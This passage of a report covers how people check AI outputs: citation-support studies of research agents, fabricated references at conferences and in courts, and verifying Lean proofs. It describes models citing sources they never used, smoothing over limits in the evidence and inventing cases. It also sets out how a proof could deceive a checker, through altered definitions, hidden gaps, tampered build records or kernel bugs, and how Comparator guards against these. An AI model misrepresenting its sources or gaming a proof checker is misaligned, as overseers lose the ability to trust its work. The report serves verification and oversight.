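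Wu and colleagues had found a similar gap in medical answers. Their automated pipeline, SourceCheckup, generated 1,200 questions from pages of the Mayo Clinic, the doctors' reference site UpToDate and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. It put the questions to five models, split the answers into statements and compared each statement with every source in the same answer. For GPT-4 with web search, 99% of the links worked and 69% of the statements had support from at least one source. But only 54% of the answers had support for every statement, partly because more than a fifth of the answers gave no sources. The share of fully supported answers was close to 80% for questions based on Mayo Clinic pages and around 30% for the Reddit questions, which were more open-ended.

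The other four models had no web access and did much worse. The cited sources supported every statement in 23% of answers from GPT-4 without search and in 8% of answers from Gemini Pro. All five models are now old, so the comparison between answering from memory and answering with search is more useful than the percentages.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) used human judges to measure citation precision and recall separately in search engines that answer in prose. Precision, the share of citations that support their statement, averaged 74.5% and ranged from 63.6% to 89.5% across the engines. Recall, the share of statements that their citations fully support, was 58.7% for Bing Chat and 67.6% for NeevaAI.

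Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine public systems, of which 168 were about debated issues and 135 came from experts in various fields. For each answer they made two grids, with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid recorded which sources the answer cited for each statement, and the other recorded which sources actually supported it. Comparing the grids shows both bad citations and good sources that the system failed to cite. These are the results for the research agents and for GPT-5's ordinary web search, as of August 2025:

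| System | Citations that support their statement | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79% | 13% |
| YouChat deep research | 72% | 75% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62% | 90% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58% | 98% |
| Gemini deep research | 50% | 54% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31% | 59% |

(The paper's text gives 40% for Gemini's citations, which conflicts with its table.) GPT-5's web search shows why an overseer might want both grids. Its sources supported about 41% of its relevant statements, but fewer than a third of its citations pointed to a source that supported the statement. A reader who followed the citations would often have missed evidence that was elsewhere in the list of sources.

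Results from different studies are hard to compare. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites scores from an earlier benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, of 78% for OpenAI's research agent and 94% for Claude with search. Most of the scores that Onweller and colleagues report are much lower. One likely reason is that they failed a citation if the source contradicted the facts, if it didn't contain them, or if the judge was uncertain. They also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a citation meant for one sentence could fail several times.

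Sources that the checker can't read also affect the score. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues couldn't retrieve about 15% of the links, because of paywalls or missing pages, and left them out. Suppose the checker can't open the sources for 10 of 100 citations, and 72 of the remaining 90 support their claims. Precision is 80% if the checker leaves out the 10 citations and 72% if it counts them as failures. It's fairer to count links that the model invented as failures, but to leave out pages behind a paywall.

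More searching doesn't necessarily make citations more accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on an agent's search-tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's citations that passed the fact check fell from 79% to 17%, and that of Claude Opus 4.6 from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers think the models had more material than they could handle, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. For example, longer searches may lead to more specific claims, which are harder to support.

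Hirsch and colleagues looked for the stage at which research agents' claims lose their support. These agents often consist of several models. One searches, another takes notes and a third, the orchestrator, writes the report. Citation recall on 20 questions was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model. The orchestrator introduced 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. Around 70% of these were missing or incomplete citations for information the orchestrator had, and the rest were statements its material didn't support. TrajectoryKit's typical error, attaching an invented statistic to a real source, was more serious.

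AI-Q's notes were much less reliable than the passages it had copied from single pages, so the researchers gave the orchestrator the passages instead. On 50 questions, precision rose from 88% to 94% and recall from 65% to 70%. The standard errors on recall were about 4 percentage points, so the gain in recall could be due to chance.

### How well judges agree

Nearly all these studies used a language model to judge support, because people couldn't have made so many judgements. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues needed about 80,000. Several studies compared samples of the model's verdicts with people's. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) did the same for 45 sets of answers from an annual competition for systems that answer from retrieved documents. Some of these studies report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they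 always agree.

| Study | Task | Agreement between people | Agreement between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Supported or not, 284 pairs | 85% | 88% |
| *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* | Full, partial or no support | Not given | 56% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Six labels, 50 sentences | Kappa 0.71 | 76%, kappa 0.62 |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Supported or not, 100 pairs | Not given | Correlation 0.62 |

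The 88% in the first row slightly overstates the model's agreement with doctors, because it measures agreement with the majority of three. The model agreed with individual doctors 85% of the time on average, the same rate at which the doctors agreed with each other. Doctors also reviewed 110 pairs from GPT-4 with search that the model had marked unsupported, and confirmed 105 of them. This suggests that the model's warnings were usually right, but doesn't show how many unsupported statements it missed.

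In the TREC comparison, most disagreements between people and the model, GPT-4o, involved partial support. Agreement rose from 56% to 72% when people edited existing labels instead of starting from scratch, though they may have left some doubtful labels unchanged. Another person who reassessed a sample of the disagreements sided with GPT-4o more often than with the original judge, and some of the original errors came from careless reading.

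Experts also make many mistakes on difficult material. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from research reports in their own fields. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the others, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of the 143, so marking every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%.

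The specialists did much better when they reviewed the work of AI checkers, and their accuracy rose to 90.9% over three further rounds. The checkers were increasingly capable, and wherever a checker disagreed with the current answer, the specialists saw its verdict and evidence and decided which answer was better supported. They corrected their own mistakes on 22.4% of the claims after seeing a correct verdict, and a wrong verdict misled them on 2.8%. The planted errors were probably easier to settle than many natural ones, since the researchers had chosen them to have clear answers.

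Huang and colleagues asked whether a claim holds up against the wider literature, which is harder than asking whether one cited source supports it. Still, their results give reason not to treat an expert's first verdict as the correct answer when measuring an automated judge's accuracy.

### Why the check stays costly

People take a long time to check each claim. In the study by Hirsch and colleagues, graduate students took about 10 minutes to compare one sentence with the material the agent had received. GPT-5's deep research answers in *DeepTRACE* contained 142 statements on average. At 10 minutes per statement, a person would need almost 24 hours to check one answer.

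Checking a citation requires obtaining the source, but some sources are behind paywalls, and web pages change or disappear. An overseer who runs the agent can avoid much of this difficulty by saving each page as the agent retrieves it. Hirsch and colleagues checked citations against such records, which also showed whether the agent had retrieved the link it cited. Someone who receives only the finished report has to find the sources again.

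Long sources take a lot of effort to read, but reading only fragments leads to errors. Huang and colleagues tested four older fact-checking programs that rely on short search excerpts. The programs rejected between 42% and 63% of the supported claims, often because the evidence was spread over a whole document. A general research agent, GPT-Researcher, made the opposite error. It rejected only about 1% of supported claims but, judging from its other scores, accepted roughly three-quarters of the unsupported ones, because it counted sources on the same topic as support.

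The researchers' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, first searches for relevant documents and then asks detailed questions about each one. It was right 83% of the time and cost $1.16 per claim. Checking ten related claims together reduced the cost to $0.21 and the accuracy to 76%.

Claims that combine several sources are even harder to check. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) describes one report's claim that three techniques together would keep a very large AI model fast. The sources showed that each technique could cut costs in particular settings, but none had tested all three together. A checker who looked up the techniques one by one would have found support for each and could have missed that nobody had shown the combination would keep the model fast.

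Reports also state findings without their conditions. In another of the researchers' examples, a report concluded that one way of generating images was more promising than systems like Stable Diffusion. One of its sources, a paper on the image generator Emu3, reported that people preferred Emu3's pictures to those of a Stable Diffusion model. But Emu3 scored lower on an automated test, according to a table in the same paper. Someone who stopped reading at the first supporting passage would have accepted the claim.

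Singha Roy and colleagues call this smoothing, and built a checker to measure it. One agent searches the cited documents for evidence in favour of a claim and another looks for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A model then rates the claim from 1, for no smoothing, to 5. On 65 research questions, these shares of the main conclusions scored 3 or more, which the researchers consider materially misleading:

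| System | Share scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% |

The exact shares are uncertain. When two people rated 73 claims, they gave the same score 58% of the time, and the model matched one of them 56% of the time. That person agreed with the model on only 62% of the claims it had rated 3 or more. But almost all disagreements were by a single point, so large differences between systems are more trustworthy than any one rating.

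The researchers reduced smoothing by giving the agent both the full text of the documents it had cited and instructions to match the strength of its claims to the evidence. The share of materially misleading claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either one alone had a much smaller effect.

No current test covers everything an overseer might want to know about a citation. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that traces a claim to its citation and the cited passage and also assesses whether the source is reliable.

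### Sources that support a claim and sources the model used

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model actually used the document to produce the statement. A model may write an answer it learned in training and then look for a document that agrees. The resulting citation is post-rationalised and can be correct or wrong. It is wrong, for instance, if the document contains the answer's key word but doesn't support the answer.

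The support check can't distinguish a faithful citation from a correct post-rationalised one, because the claim and the source are the same in both cases. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls the faithfulness of citations a critical but unverified assumption. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) repeats an earlier experiment designed to expose post-rationalised citations and adds a control. It also notes that the papers introducing three well-known search agents report answer quality but not how many citations are faithful.

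Records of which pages agents open provide more direct evidence. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna had opened only 95 of the 496 pages it cited (19%), and Claude Sonnet 5 only 34 of 1,458 (2%). Luna relied mainly on search excerpts, typically of about 585 characters. An agent can take a correct fact from an excerpt, so an unopened page doesn't prove that the citation is post-rationalised. But the agent can't have considered anything that appeared only on the full page.

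If a model adds a citation after settling on its answer, how much that matters depends on what the overseer wants to know. An overseer who needs to know whether a drug interacts with alcohol can rely on a good source that answers the question, however the model found it, but a citation added afterwards doesn't show why the model gave its answer. Post-rationalised citations can also be selective, because a model looking for agreement may pass over documents that disagree.

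### Whether readers check

Citations help readers catch errors only if someone follows them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports an experiment that recorded whether people used their mouse to check the citations in a chatbot's answers. People who checked reported less trust in the answer, even after the researchers controlled for demographics, whether the answer had citations, and whether those citations were random. It isn't clear whether people checked because they already doubted the answer or lost trust because of what they found.

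Some answers had random citations. When people checked these, their average trust was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference small enough to be chance. Checking seems to keep random citations from increasing trust, although there were only 193 such cases. The result is weak evidence of how often people open citations outside an experiment.

Many readers can't do this check properly even if they want to. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, points out that they may lack time, access to databases, fluency in the source's language or knowledge of the subject. They also have to judge whether the source is good enough for their purpose, which depends on its date, the study's design and the people it covered. Showing the supporting passage beside each claim, as WebGPT and GopherCite did for their raters, would save readers from searching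 for it, but they would still need the rest of the source to see what the passage leaves out.

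## Screening references at conferences, archives and courts

Conferences, archives and courts receive too many documents for anyone to compare every claim with its source. Checking whether the cited works exist takes much less effort, so researchers have used this check to estimate how many fabricated references get into print. Some conferences now also use it to screen papers.

### Fabricated references in published papers

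The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers come from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences), and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The first title search left 4.9% of references unmatched. The researchers then had a language model discard references to non-academic sources and repair badly extracted titles, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%.

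The share of references that they couldn't match was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. Counting only the rise as fabricated, they arrived at these estimates for August 2025:

| Collection | Fabricated share of references | Fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

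Assuming the trends continued to December, the total for 2025 is 146,932 fabricated references. The researchers consider this estimate conservative. They looked only for invented titles, so a reference with a real title but the wrong authors passed, and they were lenient about spelling. They also accepted a title they couldn't find if several papers cited it, although authors can copy a fabricated reference from each other. But anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate the estimate. Language models are probably the main cause, because the arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more fabricated references.

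Most affected papers contain only a few unmatched references. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of arXiv papers with at least half their references unmatched rose by 0.1 percentage points, while the share with up to a tenth unmatched rose by 3.6 points. A reviewer who looks up a handful of references will therefore usually miss the unmatched ones.

Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, summarizes a 2026 letter in *The Lancet* in which Topaz and colleagues report another audit. They checked 97.1 million references in about 2.5 million PubMed Central papers and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025, and to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Kim and colleagues list a later erratum in *The Lancet*, which is worth checking before reusing these figures.

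The two audits found very different rates of fabricated references in PubMed Central. Topaz and colleagues found about 51 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. The larger audit's rate was 0.27% of references, or nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, since its papers have about 51 references each. One likely reason for the difference is that Topaz and colleagues checked references with a PMID, the PubMed database's record number, which an invented work may well lack. They also counted individual references they had identified as fabricated, which makes their figure closer to a minimum.

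Estimates for a single conference vary too. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and listed 100 fabricated citations in 53 of them (about 1% of the papers). According to The Indian Express' *How AI hallucinations, fake citations are creeping into scientific research* (2026), a person confirmed the citations the software flagged. The company excluded spelling mistakes, dead links and other errors that a human might plausibly make.

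Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, found a much higher rate, with roughly one in twenty papers at the same conference having at least two likely hallucinated references. Their definition includes real papers cited with a substantially wrong author list, which GPTZero's may not. Scanning one conference's papers cost about $0.04 per paper.

### Who decides after a flag

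These NeurIPS papers had all passed peer review, and journals don't reliably catch fabricated references either. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* follows 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to journal publication. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the preprints' fabricated references.

ICLR (2026), another large machine learning conference, ran an automated check on its submissions using several databases and a web search. The program chairs, who run paper selection, reported that the check had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged papers in other languages if the authors had translated the titles into English.

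Area chairs, who each oversee the reviews of a group of papers, therefore looked at the flagged references first. The program chairs then checked all of them by hand, so at least three people reviewed each flagged paper. The program chairs rejected any paper with a confirmed fabricated reference, but its authors could appeal. The conference rejected 779 of its 19,525 submissions for breaking its rules. The chairs said fabricated references were part of the reason for this high number, but they didn't report how many papers were rejected for them or how often the software was wrong.

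ICLR had a similar policy for software that detects AI-written text. The software only picked out papers for area chairs to examine, because the organizers knew it could be wrong. Edward Tian of GPTZero told Fortune (2026) that the conference has also hired the company to check future submissions for fabricated citations. People will still need to review the flags, because GPTZero rejected many correct references in the CiteAudit tests.

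The organizers of ACL 2026, a conference on language processing, checked the references after they had accepted papers and received the final versions. An automated system flagged possible problems, and senior organizers confirmed that the cited works didn't exist. They then rejected over 100 of the accepted papers.

The NeurIPS (2026) handbook makes authors answerable for every reference and treats hallucinated citations as a violation of the conference's code of conduct. It doesn't appear to provide for an automated reference check like ICLR's. Reviewers and area chairs can flag suspected ethical violations, and ethics reviewers then comment on them, but only the program chairs can reject a paper on those grounds. The Indian Express reports that a hallucinated citation is enough for NeurIPS to reject a paper or revoke its acceptance.

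arXiv posts papers without peer review, and its moderators don't systematically check reference lists. An estimated 78.8% of fabricated references get past them. In 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced that authors could face a one-year ban if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they failed to check text from a language model. His examples include hallucinated references and a chatbot's comments left in the paper. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue has to accept any new paper before the author can submit it to arXiv. As Tay points out, Dietterich announced this on X and discussed it with *Nature*, but arXiv hadn't put it on a formal policy page.

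A failed database search wouldn't meet the standard of evidence, which matters because a false accusation could keep an honest researcher from submitting papers for a year.

### Why most flags are wrong when faults are rare

Suppose a program screens 10,000 references, of which 50 are fabricated, a rate of 0.5% that is a little above the estimate for arXiv. The program catches 95% of the fabricated references and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine ones, a lower false rejection rate than any checker in the HALLMARK results above. On average it flags 47.5 fabricated references and 199 genuine ones, so only about 19% of its flags are correct.

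The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = *pc* ÷ (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the share of references that are fabricated, *c* is the share of those that the program catches, and *f* is the share of genuine references that it flags. When *p* is small, reducing *f* helps much more than raising *c*. In the example, catching every fabricated reference would raise the share of flags that are correct only to 20%, whereas halving *f* to 1% would raise it to 32%.

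The effect on authors is even worse, because a paper has many references. If errors are independent, an honest author who cites 50 genuine works has a 64% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>). A conference that automatically rejected flagged papers would reject most of the honest ones.

A second check on the flagged references can help a great deal. The table shows what happens if the second check also catches 95% of the fabricated references that reach it:

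| Procedure | Flags left | Share that are right | Fabricated references missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 246.5 | 19% | 2.5 |
| Second check wrongly confirms 2% of the false flags | 49.1 | 92% | 4.9 |
| Second check wrongly confirms half of the false flags | 144.6 | 31% | 4.9 |

In the middle row, the two checks make mistakes independently. The last row is more realistic for two programs that search the same databases, because neither will find a paper in an obscure journal. A second check should therefore use different evidence, such as the journal's website or a copy of the paper from the author.

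The first check still saves a lot of work. At five minutes per reference, a person would need about 21 hours to check the 247 flagged references, compared with more than 830 hours for all 10,000. But some fabricated references get through, and the second check roughly doubles that number.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers cite earlier rulings to show what the law is, so a brief that cites an invented ruling relies on law that doesn't exist. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, has been collecting court documents with AI hallucinations since April 2023. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that his database had reached 1,600 examples from 35 countries by mid-2026, including 1,116 from the United States. His data show eight times as many examples in the latest year as in the year before. The database relies on public contributions,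 so it is incomplete, and some of the growth may come from people looking harder.

In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York court found that 14 of the 60 cases cited in a brief didn't exist. According to the National Law Review (2026), the defendant's lawyer had found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but he never checked the citations himself. When the court ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation, and he then filed a further brief that cited another invented case.

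In February 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla found that the lawyer had acted in bad faith. It was enough that he knew his methods were very likely to produce false citations and avoided finding out whether they had; she didn't need to find that he knew the cases were fake. She didn't object to his using AI for research and writing, but he had kept refusing to verify the results. She entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case.

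A lawyer in Louisiana also relied on AI to correct its own mistakes. After a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft, the lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the rulings cited or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. In Mississippi, another federal judge fined four lawyers a total of $8,000 after both sides in a case cited rulings that didn't exist. She also barred two of the lawyers from her district's court for two years.

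The largest penalty Mondaq describes came from the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The court fined two lawyers $45,000 each and ordered them to pay their opponents' fees of $26,315.09, for a total of $116,315.09. The judges noted that a chatbot is more likely to invent a case when no real case supports the point. An invented citation may therefore be a sign that the argument has no legal basis.

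### Testing automated checks on legal citations

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested whether AI systems could do this checking. Their benchmark, LePhantomCite, has 1,300 short texts. A thousand are excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers were likely to have used language models. The researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. Language models wrote the other 300 texts, which are summaries of rulings.

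The benchmark covers five kinds of fault:

- The cited case doesn't exist.
- The case name and the citation number belong to different cases.
- The page number is wrong.
- The quotation isn't word for word.
- The ruling doesn't support the point.

A database lookup can expose the first two, but finding the others requires reading the ruling. A GPT-5 agent that could search legal databases and the web caught 95% of the altered quotations, 83% of the misrepresented rulings and 53% of the wrong page numbers.

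Overall, GPT-5 caught 84% of the faults with search and 58% without it, but only 41% of its flags were right with search. Claude Code, a commercial agent running Claude Opus 4.8, caught 63% of the faults, and 76% of its flags were right. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark are faulty. The proportion in ordinary briefs would usually be much lower, so a larger share of the flags would be false.

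The agents also found more than ten typing errors that the original lawyers had missed. But even short excerpts took GPT-5 an average of 15 steps, and it reached the 30-step limit on 30% of them. The longest brief the researchers collected has over 1,000 citations.

Some of the mistakes came from restricted access to rulings. US court rulings are in the public domain, but no free service has all of them. The agents used CourtListener, a free nonprofit database, which had no record of 132 of the genuine citations in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of these. GPT-5 flagged only 25% because it often looked for other evidence, but it left some of the others undecided. About a fifth of the rulings the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. For many cases, only the paid services Westlaw and LexisNexis have the page numbers, so a better model alone wouldn't solve the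 problem.

Canada has a free national database, CanLII, and one Canadian tribunal has described checking whether a case exists as "a simple search". But Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that CanLII doesn't allow AI agents to search it. They recommend free access to official versions of all US rulings, and suggest that courts try screening documents automatically when people file them. Clerks could then spend less time searching for cases that don't exist.

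### Who pays for the checking

If authors don't check their references, other people have to. At conferences these are mostly volunteers, such as ICLR's area chairs, and in court they are the opposing lawyers, clerks and judges. An invented citation can take longer to check than a real one, because the checker has to search in several places before concluding that the case doesn't exist.

Fabricated references also make later checks less reliable. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* reports that Google Scholar has a growing number of entries for works that exist only as citations in other papers. A program that checks references can mistake these works for real ones.

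Better models may not reduce the total amount of checking. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive default models from the free version of ChatGPT. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.2% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, but was 6.6% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 is now several versions old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. The newer models in the test also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to verify.

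People who represent themselves in court may gain the most from AI help with drafting, but they often don't know that a chatbot can invent cases, and they usually have no access to the paid databases. Liu and colleagues warn that if courts respond only by raising penalties, these people may stop using AI, while lawyers who subscribe to the databases keep using it.

Courts can make people who don't check their citations pay for the work of checking them. In October 2026, Judge Failla ordered the lawyer in *Flycatcher* to pay $38,877.59 to the opposing attorney who had uncovered the false citations. The lawyer had argued that her investigation was unnecessary, but the judge disagreed, because courts depend on lawyers to report false citations by the other side, and the investigation had saved the court a lot of time. The opposing attorney had asked for $43,086.59, but the judge reduced the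 fees by 10%, mainly because the lawyer who had to pay them worked alone and had limited means.

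## Running a formal proof through a proof checker

Even with the best reference checker, a person still has to read sources. A program can check an entire formal proof, and it applies fixed rules instead of judging how convincing the argument looks. Most formal proofs that AI models write are in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant (a program for writing and checking formal proofs).

### A proof in three lines

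This is a complete Lean proof that if two statements are both true, they are also both true in the opposite order:

```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop)
    (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line names the theorem and lets P and Q stand for any two statements. The second line assumes a proof of "P and Q", called `h`, and then states the claim, "Q and P". The third line is the proof, which pairs the right half of `h` with the left half, in that order.

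Lean treats each statement as a type, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. Many programming languages have a type checker that stops people from, say, dividing a number by a word. Lean's kernel, the small program that decides whether a proof is valid, makes the same kind of check. Here it reasons as follows:

1. `h` is a proof of "P and Q", by assumption.
2. So `h.right` is a proof of Q, and `h.left` is a proof of P.
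3. Pairing a proof of Q with a proof of P gives a proof of "Q and P".
4. The theorem claims "Q and P", so the proof is valid.

If the two halves of the last line were swapped, step 3 would give "P and Q", and the kernel would reject the proof even though the claim is obviously true.

The kernel's job is harder than this example suggests. It may have to calculate to compare two statements, for instance to confirm that 2 + 2 and 4 are the same number. It also has to check every new definition of a kind of object, such as a list or a tree, because a badly formed definition can lead to a contradiction. The kernel uses shortcuts to do all this quickly, but they add code that could contain mistakes.

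### Why the proof's size and origin don't matter

People and models usually use tactics, which are programs that look for the steps of a proof, rather than writing out every step themselves. With Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics for Lean, the last line of the example could be `by tauto`, which calls a tactic for simple logical truths. Lean turns whatever the tactic finds into a full proof in its basic language, which it passes to the kernel.

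A buggy tactic, or a model that guesses or misunderstands the problem, may therefore produce a bad proof, but the kernel will reject it. An overseer doesn't need to know which model wrote the proof or how many attempts failed first. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether the accounts balance without knowing the business. Necula's proof-carrying code similarly had the producer supply a proof and the receiver check it.

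A proof's size affects only how long the check takes. The kernel checks a library one theorem at a time, and when a proof uses an earlier theorem, the kernel normally needs only that theorem's statement, because it has already checked that theorem's proof. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) point out that people can also build on a library theorem without understanding its proof, since Lean checks that they apply it correctly. In August 2026, Claude wrote a proof with 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines, according to Anthropic, and it passed the same checks people use for short proofs.

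Human reviewers find long proofs much harder to check. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. According to Xataka, twelve referees spent four years on it and were still only "99%" sure it was correct. In 2003, Hales started a project to have a computer check the proof, and it finished in 2014.

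The kernel doesn't learn from data or judge plausibility, and it gives the same result on the same proof every time. This addresses a worry that Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* raises, that using one computer program to check another's work is circular. It would be circular if the checker were another language model, which could accept the same plausible mistake.

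### From a successful build to a full check

The kernel is only one part of Lean, and the rest of the system can give a user the wrong idea of what the kernel has checked. Lean's reference manual therefore describes a series of increasingly strict checks, and which one a user needs depends on where the proof came from. The manual calls a proof attempt honest if it was meant to produce a valid proof, even if it contains mistakes, and malicious if it was written to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It classes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious.

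This precaution is sensible because a developer who trains or selects a model for getting proofs accepted also selects for any trick that gets a bad proof accepted, whatever the model's motives.

These are the manual's four levels:

| Check | What it adds | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The build succeeds | Catches an unfinished proof of this theorem and honest bugs in tactics | The libraries it uses are honest, complete and free of false axioms |
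| The proof uses only standard axioms | Catches gaps in earlier theorems and extra assumptions | The authors of the libraries are honest |
| A separate program replays the stored proof | Catches theorems that entered the library without a proper check | Nobody has tampered with the computer, the stored files or the meaning of the statement |
| Comparator builds the proof in isolation and matches it to a trusted statement | Catches deliberately deceptive proofs, and faults in one kernel if a second kernel doesn't share them | The trusted statement is right, the isolation works, Lean's logic is sound and no fault affects every kernel used |

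None of these checks can tell whether the formal statement means what the user intended.

When Lean's code editor shows two blue ticks beside a theorem, the kernel has accepted its proof. Running Lean's build command, `lake build`, on the file gives the same assurance if it finishes without errors or warnings. One easy mistake is to build a project that leaves out the file with the main theorem. The Lean community's checklist, *Did you prove it?*, includes a question about this.

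**The axioms.** Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a proof and come back to it later. Suppose a model proves a theorem with the help of an earlier lemma whose only proof is `sorry`. The theorem will still have its blue ticks, because it does follow from the lemma. The command `#print axioms` exposes the gap by listing everything the theorem takes for granted, including what the earlier results take for granted. A complete proof should list no axioms beyond these three:

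- `propext`, which states that two statements are equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound`, which lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, as when they treat 1/2 and 2/4 as the same number.
- `Classical.choice`, which provides a member of any collection that has at least one.

These are standard assumptions in Lean. If the list contains `sorryAx`, some part of the proof is missing. Any other name means the theorem depends on an extra assumption, which could be false or even be the theorem itself.

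Some extra axioms come from long calculations. An author can run a calculation as ordinary compiled code and have the kernel accept the result without checking it, which is faster but means trusting Lean's compiler too. Since version 4.29.0, each such calculation appears as a separate axiom. Independent checkers can't confirm these results because they have no access to the compiler, so an overseer who wants a full check should ask for a proof that doesn't rely on such calculations.

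A Lean file can contain programs as well as proofs, and those programs can interfere with Lean's record of which theorems the kernel has checked. To catch this, the tool lean4checker takes the theorems and proofs that Lean stored during the build and runs them through the kernel again. This also catches accidental bugs in how Lean keeps that record. But lean4checker assumes that the stored files have a valid format, and it runs only after the build. A hostile file may already have taken over the computer by then, and in that case no later check on that computer can be trusted.

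### Matching the proof to a trusted statement

Comparator, the manual's strictest check, deals with this problem by keeping the untrusted build separate from the step that decides whether the proof passes. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the nonprofit that develops Lean, made it for a series of competitions in which AI systems solve olympiad problems. The manual recommends it for high-risk cases, including competitions with large prizes and "unaligned AI". Anyone checking proofs because they don't trust the model faces such a case.

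The user writes a "challenge" file, which contains the theorem's statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. The model supplies a "solution" file with the same statement and a proof. As Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, describes the process, the program then goes through these steps:

1. It builds both files in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer that limits what their code can change.
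2. It exports the results in a plain format that contains the proof but no code that could run.
3. It checks that the solution's theorem has the same statement as the challenge, and that every definition in that statement is also the same.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms the user has permitted.
5. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user has turned on this option, through nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

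The other levels lack step 3. If a solution changed the definition of "prime", its theorem could look exactly like the one in the challenge but mean something else. Comparator would reject that solution.

The guarantee holds only if the user controls the challenge file and everything it imports, and has not built the solution on the same computer beforehand. The sandbox must also work, and the recommended command already includes a workaround for one known weakness in it. The kernel must be correct too, although with nanoda turned on, only one of the two kernels has to be. The sample settings in the documentation leave nanoda off.

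Comparator is also less reliable when the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. The documentation gives the example of a challenge to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false. A solver could fill in "the Riemann hypothesis" as the answer and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so a person or another program has to check the answer as well.

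### Faults in Lean's kernel

Like any program, the kernel can have bugs. A false rejection does little harm, since the model can usually write the step another way or the user can raise a time limit. A false acceptance is far more serious because, in logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. Someone who gets the kernel to accept one contradiction can use it to prove anything. Programmers call a bug that makes this possible a soundness bug.

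Lean's developers fixed several bugs in the summer of 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026) announced the fix on 22 July. Exploiting that bug required a hostile program running alongside the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in simpler ways. The bug didn't affect comparator.

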